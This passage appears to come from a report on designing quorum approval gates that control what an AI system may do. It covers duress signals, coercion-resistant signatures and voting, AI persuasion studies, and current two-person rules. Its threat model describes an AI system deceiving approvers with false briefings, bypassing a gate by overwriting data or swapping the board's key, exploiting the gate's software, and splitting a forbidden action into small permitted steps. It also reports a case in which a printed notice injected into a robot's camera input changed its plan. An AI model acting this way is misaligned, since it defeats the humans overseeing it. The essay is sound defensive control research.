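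*Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) shows how easily an attacker can defeat this arrangement. The paper assumes that he knows how the system works, watches what the victim types, and can make her log in more than once, using her passwords in the order he chooses. If he needs only one genuine login and doesn't mind a false one, he can make her log in twice with different passwords, one of which must be real. If a single alarm would ruin his plan, a second login can only hurt him, but he can make her write down both passwords and then pick one himself at random, which works half the time.

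They propose different schemes for different attackers:

- Against someone who has to leave soon, such as a robber at a cash machine, the account locks whenever the victim uses two different passwords within a set time. It locks whichever came first, so the robber doesn't learn which was real.
- Against someone who can wait, the victim's password is five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words are a panic password, and anything else is an error. She can invent new panic passwords for as long as he keeps asking, and most typing mistakes produce an error instead of a false alarm.

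Clark and Hengartner give an employer as their example of an attacker who can wait. Their schemes also assume that the server is honest and that the attacker can't get the password reset. An employer who runs the company's computers may be able to read a duress signal, so a board's signals have to go to someone outside the company.

A server can discard a forced vote while reporting that it counted it, but a gate can't as easily hide that it ignored a forced approval, because an attacker can often find out whether an archive still exists. The mandatory delay described earlier would help. The gate accepts the forced approval, starts its usual two-day wait and alerts the people who hold vetoes, who then have two days to get the member to safety before they cancel the request. Vetoes also need to be a normal event, because if they are used only in response to alarms, the attacker can infer from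 the cancellation that someone raised one.

The member also has to be willing to use the signal. If her son is a hostage, she may reasonably decide not to take the risk.

### Funkspiel schemes

In 1942 German agents captured Lauwers, a radio operator for the Allied underground in the Netherlands. London had trained him to garble every sixteenth letter of his messages and to stop doing so if captured. The Germans knew that such checks existed and had three of his old messages. In two of them, the sixteenth letter happened to be the "o" in "stop", so he convinced them that his check was to misspell that word.

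Håstad, Jonsson and colleagues (2000), in *Funkspiel Schemes*, turned his trick into cryptography for devices such as bank cards. ("Funkspiel", or radio game, was the German name for using a captured transmitter.) In their simplest scheme:

1. The device and a monitoring centre share a secret number.
2. With each message, the device sends a short code computed from the message and the current secret. It then replaces the secret with a new one computed from it and deletes the old one.
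3. If the device detects a break-in, it overwrites the secret with a random number.
4. The attacker opens the device and finds a secret. To check it against old messages he would have to run the computation backwards, which isn't feasible, so he can't tell whether it is genuine.
5. He uses it, and the centre sees that his codes are wrong.

Under the scheme, the attacker can't tell that the secret has changed, and he can't make a correct code afterwards. These two properties need separate proofs, and both depend on the centre keeping its copy of the secret safe. The messages also need a separate layer of protection, since otherwise anyone who can alter a code in transit can cause a false alarm.

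A device can detect drilling but not a threat to its owner. A board could let a panic password trigger the change of secret, and an attacker who later examined the device would find no sign of the change. In one variant, the altered device remains consistent with everything it has ever sent, but each forged code has a 50% chance of passing. A bank can tolerate that risk because it would very likely catch a thief by his fifth withdrawal. The risk is too high for an archive, since an attacker who wants it erased needs only one success. Håstad and colleagues mention that each code can include more secret bits, and 20 bits would cut the chance of a forged code passing to about one in a million.

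Lauwers sent his signal correctly, but it did no good because staff in London were used to careless operators and took the wrong check for a mistake. Duress alarms for board members would have the same problem. If members are coerced in one approval in 10,000 but set off the alarm by accident in one in 1,000, ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Those rates are invented, but coercion is bound to be rare, so whoever receives the alarms needs a rule to investigate every one.

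### Monotone signatures

Naccache and colleagues start from a case of successful coercion, in which kidnappers force a government to hand over the key that signs its identity cards. The kidnappers test the key, release the hostage and start printing cards that are indistinguishable from real ones. Replacing every genuine card would be very expensive.

Their remedy resembles the secret features that central banks put into banknotes and announce only when forgeries appear:

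1. The authority makes each signature with several secret keys, but publishes the means to check only some of them. The rest of the signature looks like random numbers.
2. Under threat, it reveals the keys that the attacker is able to test.
3. When the threat is over, it publishes one of the remaining checks.
4. Genuine signatures from before the attack pass the new check, and the attacker's forgeries fail it.

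The attacker may know exactly how the scheme works, but he must not be able to tell how many hidden checks remain. The authority must withhold at least one key while under threat, and everyone who verifies signatures must receive the update.

*On the Incoercibility of Digital Signatures*, by Fraser, Garms and Quaglia, observes that forgeries are valid until the update, so the scheme would expose them only after a gate had acted on them. It could still help an investigator work out afterwards which entries in a long list of approvals came from stolen keys. It wouldn't identify approvals that a frightened member gave with her own complete set of keys, since those contain every hidden feature.

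### Fake credentials in elections

Voting researchers have studied coercion most thoroughly. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, consider an attacker who may order a voter to choose a candidate, vote at random, stay at home or hand over her keys. They call a scheme coercion-resistant if he can't tell whether she obeyed. Their own scheme works like this:

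1. At registration, each voter privately receives a secret credential. The registrar publishes the voters' names with encrypted copies of their credentials.
2. To vote, she posts her encrypted choice and encrypted credential anonymously.
3. If someone coerces her, she gives him a fake credential or votes with one in front of him. Later, when she is alone, she votes with the real one.
4. The officials shuffle the ballots and compare the encrypted credentials with the list. They drop the ballots that don't match, without learning whose they were.

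The attacker must not interfere with registration or control most of the officials. The voter needs an anonymous connection, because anyone who can see who has voted can force people to abstain. Other people also have to post some fake ballots, or the number of rejected ballots would expose the coerced voters.

People seem able to use fake credentials. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) reports a study of 150 participants, a quarter of whom had faced coercion or knew someone who had. 96% understood fake credentials, and 90% managed to vote with their real one. A 10% failure rate matters more on a board of five than in an election, though board members could practise.

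The board's small size is a larger obstacle. In an election with 100,000 voters, an attacker learns almost nothing about any one voter from the result. But if he forces three members of a three-of-five board to approve and the gate doesn't open, he knows that at least one of them deceived him. If he controls only two, each can blame the other members. Fake credentials therefore protect members best against an attacker who controls less than a quorum, but the quorum requirement already stops that attacker.

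### Evidence for the auditor is evidence for the coercer

Several remedies for careless or dependent judgment involve keeping a record of how each member voted and why. A coercer could use the same record to check whether a member had obeyed him.

Clark and Hengartner did not resolve this conflict. A voter who doesn't trust the server wants proof that it counted her real ballot and discarded the one she was forced to cast. If she has that proof, the attacker can demand to see it. A signer's written reasons can also reveal whether she obeyed. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in votes from their model because a coercer could tell a voter to write a particular random string and then look for it in the published results. A superior could likewise dictate an odd phrase for a board member's statement and then look for it.

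Fraser and colleagues offer a partial solution. In their schemes, a coerced signer can make a fake signature that passes the public check, and she can hand over her keys and a false history of how she made it. Only a designated authenticator can tell that the signature is fake. A gate that relied on the public check alone would open for the fake. It would also need the authenticator's result, and a delay before acting so that a refusal didn't immediately expose the signer.

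This suggests that only an outside auditor should be able to read a board's individual votes and reasons. Members should get no copy they could show to anyone, and the chief executive should learn only whether the request passed. But this secrecy would let a dishonest member willingly approve a harmful request, send a duress signal with it and later use the signal as an excuse. It would also give attackers a reason to threaten the auditor.

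The right amount of secrecy depends on who is more likely to pressure the signers. Colleagues can safely see each other's recorded votes if the main danger is a criminal outside the company, but probably not if it is the chief executive.

### Persuasion by AI systems

None of these schemes helps a member who was talked into approving, because she has no coercion to signal. This limitation matters more when an AI system drafts the request and answers the members' questions, and its training rewarded approval.

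Experiments published in 2025 found that AI systems can change people's views in one conversation. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and education, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81% higher than against a human debater. The 95% interval is wide, from 26% to 161%. Without the details, GPT-4 had no clear advantage.

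*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, across 707 political issues. A model set up to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. How a model was trained and instructed mattered more than its size or its use of personal details. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

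A third experiment is closer to a board's situation because its questions had correct answers, unlike questions of political opinion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct quiz answers while a persuader argued for a right or a wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised their accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones. It was more persuasive than humans who earned a bonus for succeeding.

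The volunteers who saw the consequence stated on screen approved 24.2% of harmful requests. As a rough illustration, if a persuasive system raised that rate by 15 percentage points, a three-of-five board of these volunteers would approve about 30% of harmful requests instead of 9.5%, even if their mistakes were unrelated. Their mistakes would be related, though, because all five would have talked to the same system.

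Quiz takers had little at stake, no colleagues to ask, and only minutes to decide, while a board would have days. On the other hand, the models in these experiments are now old. In practice, the party requesting an action shouldn't be the only source of arguments about it. Someone should have the job of presenting the case against every serious request, and if an AI system helps with that, it should be a different system from the one making the request.

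### Making refusal safe and cheap

Even if cryptography hides a member's refusal, it can't protect their salary. Many countries make judges hard to dismiss so that their rulings don't put their pay at risk. Board members need similar protections: a fixed term, pay that doesn't depend on their votes, and removal only for stated causes and only by people who don't file requests. A fixed term also limits the damage a careless member can do.

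Not every member needs this protection. The chief executive may have the power to dismiss at most m − 1 members, the same limit that applies to insiders on a security council. On a three-of-five board, that is two members, so the other three need secure positions.

Some thresholds hide who refused better than others. If a three-of-five board rejects a request after everyone has voted, the chief executive knows that at least three members refused, so each member is more likely than not to have refused. If all five have to approve, one refusal is enough, and any of the five could have made it. A unanimous rule blocks many more sound requests, but it is the best at concealing the identity of a lone objector.

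Members who are afraid to object alone could use the method in *SeCritMass* (2024), a design for secret petitions. Each signature stays encrypted until a set number of people have signed, and then all the names become readable together. Two or three members could object this way without any of them having to go first. Collecting approvals this way would be a mistake, because in a group of five, revealing three names would also identify the two members who had not approved.

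Saying no should also take less effort than saying yes. Members may explain a refusal but shouldn't have to. The company should limit how often anyone can resubmit a rejected request. If each attempt at a harmful request has a 9.5% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of ten will pass.

The flawed test requests described earlier also make it easier for members to refuse real ones. A member who receives a flawed test every two months has to refuse several requests a year to do her job properly. Her colleagues and superiors get used to seeing requests fail, so a refusal she makes for reasons of conscience won't stand out.

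## Which gaps matter when a quorum controls what an AI system may do

A company that has a quorum control what an AI system may do doesn't always need all eight claims to hold. If it only wants to stop outsiders from giving the system orders, it can accept board members who all think alike. But if it is worried about its own chief executive, it needs members who don't owe the chief executive their jobs. The quorums that companies and lawmakers have set up so far address only some of these dangers.

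### Two people for access to model weights

Anthropic described its two-party rule in a 2025 report on its security measures. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. The rule is partly meant to reduce the chance that an attacker who takes over a single account can reach the weights. The record of an approval would show that two accounts took part and what reason the first employee gave, but not whether the second person considered that reason.

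That is probably enough against a stolen account. According to Anthropic's announcement, the rule was one of more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The security standard behind them also covered "basic insiders" but not sophisticated ones. As thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's stricter 2026 policy requires security to protect against insider threats, and Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the CEO. A second approver does little to guard against a CEO who can dismiss them.

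Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, only authorized staff have interface access to unreleased model weights, and that access is monitored and rate-limited. Limiting access to authorized staff reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but stopping one of them from acting alone requires a separate rule.

### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of wanted people. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 14*, an organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities, the most obvious users of such systems, are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

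The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept the rule's wording but delayed its application until 2 December 2027, so in December 2026 it doesn't yet bind anyone. Systems already on the market by the 2027 date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The wording requires most of what claims 4 to 7 describe: different people who know enough to judge and who check separately. But lawmakers expected much weaker evidence of this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, a copy of the act's explanatory preamble, the two people may belong to the same organization, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries may be a sufficient record. Such a log would show that two accounts confirmed the match, but not whether the second person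 saw the first one's answer before looking at the face.

### Signed approvals for AI agents

Some 2026 designs for AI agents would keep better records. An *HDP* token records who authorized a task and, in ordinary language, what they authorized. It gains a signed entry each time one agent passes work to another. In the first version, all the signatures use the issuer's key. If a company server issues the tokens, a valid record proves that the server signed this history, but the person named in it may not have signed anything.

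For joint approval under HDP, one person issues a token and a second person then issues another that refers to the first. The second approver will therefore usually know that someone has already approved, as in a primed check. An agent can also describe its own step misleadingly, and HDP can't detect this from the signatures.

The Accountability Proof Block, which Fernandez (2026) introduces in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, deals with an agent that has stopped because its behaviour has drifted too far from an approved baseline for too long. Only a person may then let it resume, refuse permission or change the baseline. The record has three parts:

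1. The system writes an evidence block, which contains the measured drift, the time, a unique event number, the cause of the halt, and hashes of the baseline and the activity log.
2. The person adds a decision block with their name, decision, reasons and the scope of the permission.
3. The person signs both blocks together, so nobody can change either one without invalidating the signature.

A multi-person version requires k different registered people to sign the same two blocks. Their signatures stay separate, so the record shows which keys were used. But everyone signs one shared statement of reasons, so an investigator couldn't tell who wrote it or whether the others had reasons of their own.

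Fernandez calls the block "an accountability mechanism, not an access-control mechanism". Someone with a valid key can sign a harmful decision, and the record will attribute it to that key. Fernandez proves that the signer can't later deny the decision, but assumes that nobody has stolen the key, so the proof establishes only key-holder non-repudiation.

*AuthGuard-R* checks a robot's actions one by one. In its main example, an operator signs a mission to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and that packages should go to Station 103, and the language model changes the plan. The new route is safe, but nobody authorized it, so one gate rejects it even though a separate safety gate would let it through. The record shows that each action lay within a mission signed with the operator's key, but not that the mission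 was sensible.

### Four dangers for one board

None of these records would establish all eight claims, but a company may not need them all. For the archive board, the most important claims depend on who or what the company is trying to stop:

| Danger | What matters most | Reason | What extra signers add |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider or AI system without keys | Claims 1 and 2, and a gate with no way around it | Without enough shares, it can't make the signature | More shares to steal, but no help if there is a way around the gate |
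| An AI system that proposes the action and writes the briefing | Claims 6 and 7: understanding and independent judgment | One false statement can mislead every member | Very little, unless they bring separate evidence |
| A leader or faction that appoints the signers | Claims 4 and 8: different people who are free to refuse | The leader can pick people who will agree and replace those who don't | Little if the same leader picks them, much more if someone else does |
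| A very large number of requests | Claim 6, and above all attention | Nobody can read them all carefully | More work for everyone, which can make the checking worse |

### An outsider or an AI system without keys

An AI system without shares can't produce the board's signature, however careless the members are. Their judgment matters only once a request from the system reaches them.

Early tests of such gates went well. AuthGuard-R reports 240 attack trials on two language models. The models' plans followed the attacker's change to the mission in 109 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 unauthorized actions. Fernandez simulated 2,000 attempts to pass a two-signature rule with one stolen key, and none succeeded. These results are not surprising, because a simple program should be able to compare an action with a mission or count valid signatures. They don't show whether the gates would withstand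 an AI system that tries to break into the computer running them.

That attack is a realistic worry. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities, reports that new AI models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. A system that can find such flaws might find one in the gate. The gate should therefore be a small program on its own hardware, which the AI system can't administer.

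The gate also has to cover every route to the action. Surapani and colleagues apply an old security principle, complete mediation, under which software checks every action when it is attempted instead of relying on permission granted at the start. They list this kind of run-time enforcement as one of the two main unsolved gaps in AI authorization.

For the archive, complete mediation means that the storage system must accept erase commands only from the gate. If the AI system's own account can delete files, it can bypass the quorum. The AI system might also destroy the archive without an "erase" command, by overwriting the files with blanks, deleting the key to an encrypted copy or canceling the storage contract. A list of forbidden commands will probably miss something, so storage that blocks any change to the archive without the board's signature would be safer.

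The board's public key needs the same protection. If the AI system could replace it with its own key, it could sign any approval itself without forging the board's signature. In Fernandez's design, the AI system can read the list of approved keys but can't change it, and any change requires a signed human decision.

HDP and the Accountability Proof Block both use Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, so the recent doubts about those curves apply to them too. AuthGuard-R mentions ML-DSA, a standard post-quantum scheme, as an alternative.

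### An AI system that writes the briefing

Suppose the AI system proposes to erase copy B and writes a briefing that says copy A is intact. All five members read the briefing carefully, decide separately and feel free to refuse. They will probably all approve the erasure even if copy A is not intact.

Adding signatures hardly changes this. In the earlier illustration with false briefings, requiring five signatures instead of three lowered the board's failure rate only from 5.1% to 5%. With three signatures, the rate falls to about 2.6% if one member arranges a test of copy A that the AI system can't influence, the test exposes half of the false briefings, and a bad result stops the request.

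In the Accountability Proof Block, only the AI system's own software can correctly produce the evidence block, because nothing else has the baseline, the drift measurement and the log. Fernandez proves that the system can't forge a person's signature and that a person can't secretly alter the evidence. But none of the five attackers in the paper's threat model is a system that writes false evidence and waits for an honest person to sign it. If a system did this, every check would pass. The signer couldn't deny the approval and would be recorded as responsible despite having been deceived.

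The evidence block also contains hashes where a signer would want the contents. A hash of the activity log lets an investigator confirm later that nobody has changed the log, but it doesn't help the signer decide whether to let the agent resume. Each signer should therefore get the log itself, preferably from equipment that the agent can't write to.

A board could adopt AuthGuard-R's practice of labeling each value with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera or the language model. In AuthGuard-R, sensitive fields, including the destination, normally accept only values from an authenticated operator or supervisor. In a board's briefing, "copy A is intact" could carry a label showing whether it came from the AI system or the storage hardware. The label wouldn't make the statement true, but members could use such labels to decide which statements to check first.

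A board that finds the briefing too technical may ask another AI system to check it. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including for safety evaluations, and warn that people may struggle to understand and verify that oversight. A board relying on an AI reviewer has the same problem on a smaller scale. The reviewer is still useful if it comes from a different developer and reads the storage data directly, because it can catch false statements that the members would miss. If it reads only the first system's briefing, it can catch contradictions but not a false account that is internally consistent.

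### A leader who appoints the signers

A leader who appoints the board can get its approval without forging a signature or deceiving anyone. He can choose three loyal friends, give one person two shares under different names, or keep replacing members until three of them agree. These members may understand the request perfectly, but they approve it because he appointed them to do so.

Rules about who joins the board matter more here than rules about how its members sign. The chief executive can dismiss at most two members of this board, and the same limit should apply to appointments. Otherwise, he could wait for the independent members' terms to end and replace them with friends.

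Fernandez's rule that only a signed human decision can change the list of signers protects the list from the AI system and from outsiders. It gives less protection from a faction, which can remove everyone else from the list once it controls enough keys to meet the threshold. A five-member board could make this harder by requiring four members and an outside body to approve any change in membership. The delay that applies to serious actions should apply to these changes too, so that a member about to be removed has time to warn someone.

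Existing two-person rules offer little protection against a leader. European law allows both verifiers to work for the same organization, so they may report to the person who wants the match confirmed. In a company, a second approver who reports to the first has a reason not to refuse. Either arrangement can still catch an honest mistake or expose a stolen account.

### The last people who can refuse

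Leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this check, because a leader who can replace staff with AI systems no longer needs the staff's cooperation. If AI systems do most of an organization's work and a board approves only the most serious actions, the board's members may be the only people left who can stop an action by refusing.

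A small board of signers can probably replace a large staff as a check on abusive orders only if its members are far more willing to object than ordinary employees. Suppose an abusive order used to pass through 200 employees, each with a 1% chance of objecting openly or telling someone outside. The chance that at least one would do so was 87%. With five signers who each have the same 1% chance, it is 5%. To restore the 87%, each signer would need a 33% chance of objecting. These figures are invented, and they assume that people decide separately. Even with a large staff, one employee's objection often changed nothing.

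One reply is that a quorum is still better than one person deciding alone. A leader who holds the only key needs nobody's consent. If he needs three signatures from five people he appointed, and each has an 80% chance of going along, he will get them 94% of the time, which is only a small improvement. If all five must sign, he will succeed just 33% of the time. The people he asked to sign would also find out what he was planning, and even those who couldn't stop him could warn a court, a regulator or a newspaper.

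The reply seems right about the leader's chances, but a weak quorum can also make his action look legitimate. A leader who acts alone can't easily pretend that others agreed, but if three loyal friends sign, he can claim that the board authorized the action, and outsiders who trust the signature may be slower to resist. The board is therefore safer with a public record of who appointed each member than with a signature that hides both the members and the people who appointed them.

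The same argument applies to the gate. If a leader orders human engineers to remove it, they can refuse, but AI systems that have replaced the engineers might comply. At least one necessary part of the gate should therefore be outside the leader's control. For example, an independent storage company could keep the archive and its own copy of the board's public key, and refuse to erase anything without a valid signature. The leader would then have to persuade people who don't work for him, or break into their systems.

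### More requests than the board can read

Suppose the AI system sends 96 requests in an eight-hour day, or one every five minutes. At 33 seconds each, the median for the volunteers who saw the consequence stated on screen, a board member would spend 53 minutes a day on requests and might still miss many of the harmful ones. If each request needed ten minutes, she would spend 16 hours. Two more members would have to do the same work, and all three would probably get worse at reviewing as the day went on.

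Europe's two-person rule could run into this problem. A camera system in a busy place may produce many possible matches a day, and Recital 73 warns against "unnecessary burden or delays". Two people who confirm hundreds of matches may stop looking closely at the faces but still produce perfect log entries.

A company can avoid a flood of requests by having the board approve a class of small actions in advance. But a long series of permitted actions can add up to something nobody would have approved. If the AI system may delete up to one gigabyte of old files at a time, it can delete a thousand gigabytes in a thousand steps. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on such combinations as the other main open gap. An advance approval should therefore set a total limit, such as ten gigabytes a month, and the gate should keep count. Actions beyond the limit would go to the board, which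 would have few enough requests to read them properly.

### Letting a proof check part of the request

Software could also take over the parts of a decision that don't need human judgment. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, June 2026) proposes that an AI agent attach to an action a proof that the action satisfies a formal policy. An ordinary signature shows whose key approved the action, not whether it follows such a policy. The gate could check the proof without trusting the agent or repeating its calculations.

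The method turns each statement in the policy into an expression that equals 0 if the statement is true and a positive number if it is false:

- "x equals y" becomes (x − y)².
- "P and Q" becomes P + Q, which is 0 only if both parts are 0.
- "P or Q" becomes P × Q, which is 0 if either part is 0.
- "P holds for every row of a table" becomes the sum of P over all the rows.

Suppose the board's policy allows the erasure of copy 2 only if copy 1 or an off-site copy is intact. Each intact copy has a checksum of 31, a number that software computes from the files and that usually changes if they do. If the request names copy r, and the two other copies have checksums a and b, the policy becomes

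(r − 2)² + (a − 31)² × (b − 31)².

Suppose copy 1 is damaged and has a checksum of 28. If the off-site copy still has 31, a request to erase copy 2 gives 0 + 9 × 0 = 0 and passes. If the off-site copy is also damaged and has 33, the result is 0 + 9 × 4 = 36, and the request fails. A cryptographic proof system turns a result of 0 into a short certificate. Some versions let the gate check the certificate without seeing the private data behind it.

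Certificates can also cover conclusions that depend on earlier steps. Gabbay's example is a table of powers in which each entry points to the one it came from, so 2² = 4 depends on 2¹ = 2, which depends on 2⁰ = 1. A table that contains only 2² = 4 fails because the supporting steps are missing, even though the entry is true. A history of which files came from which others has a similar structure, so a certificate could in principle show that no part of a file leaving the company came from staff medical records.

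With such certificates, the members wouldn't have to check copy numbers or checksums, and could spend their time deciding whether the company should erase the copy at all. If there were many actions to approve, they could sign the policy once and let the gate accept routine actions that came with a certificate. This looks like the best use of the idea, since a proof checker doesn't become less accurate as the number of actions grows.

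Gabbay points out that a certificate doesn't prove that the policy is right. The policy above would let the company erase copy 2 an hour before a planned shutdown destroyed the other copies. The certificate is also only as reliable as the numbers it's based on. If the AI system reports a checksum of 31 for a copy it never read, the arithmetic will be correct even if the copy is damaged. The storage hardware should therefore measure the checksums and sign them with a key that the AI system can't use.

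Gabbay outlines the approach but leaves open how organizations should write and audit their policies. Whoever writes the policy also holds power, because it determines which actions the board will never see. A leader could draft a policy with a gap that serves their own interests and have a friendly board approve it. Changing a policy should require at least as many signatures as the most serious action it allows, and outsiders should be able to read it before it takes effect.

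### Fewer signatures to stop than to start

Suppose an erasure has begun and one member notices that the request named the wrong archive. If stopping it took three signatures, she would have to find two colleagues while the files disappeared. If each of the five members had a 60% chance of noticing the mistake in time, independently of the others, at least one would notice 99% of the time, but three or more would notice only 68% of the time. Any one member should be able to stop an erasure, because a mistaken stop usually causes some delay, while a mistaken erasure can destroy the whole archive.

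The AI Act distinguishes between stopping a system and acting on its output. In the European Commission's text, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. It sets no minimum number of people for this, but it requires at least two to act on a biometric match.

In Fernandez's design, stopping the agent requires no signature, because the software halts it when monitoring fails. The agent can resume by itself if the problem soon clears, but otherwise it stays stopped until someone signs. Anthropic's two-party permissions also end without anyone acting. In both cases, a missed message or an absent colleague leaves the AI system with less power, which is usually safer than leaving it with more.

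A low threshold for stopping the system also reduces what an attacker gains from threatening one member, because she could interrupt the system but not start anything on her own. Pausing it takes her less courage than opposing a decision that three colleagues have already signed, especially if pauses are routine.

Letting one person stop the system has drawbacks. If each of five board members had a 1% chance of stopping it by mistake in any week, there would be two or three needless interruptions a year. An attacker might also want the system stopped. AuthGuard-R describes research in which false but plausible warnings kept a robot from working. These interruptions are a nuisance for an archive, but stopping an AI system that controls hospital equipment could hurt patients. This is why the AI Act requires the system to halt "in a safe state", which the system's designers have to work out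 in advance.

The board also needs a rule for disagreements. If one member can stop the system again as soon as the other three restart it, she has a permanent veto. The board could let each member stop a given action once, hear her reasons, and then let any three members restart it. That member would need new information to stop it again.

Some commands that seem only to stop something also remove a protection. Turning off an AI system that watches for intruders, halting a backup and pausing the gate could all help an attacker. The board should sort commands by what they do, not what they are called, so that one person can pause an erasure but pausing the gate takes the full quorum.

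An emergency stop shouldn't depend on the AI system's cooperation or on a cryptographic key, since a board member may have lost her share of the key. A night technician who sees the wrong files disappearing should be able to disconnect the storage system by hand, without a share of the board's key.
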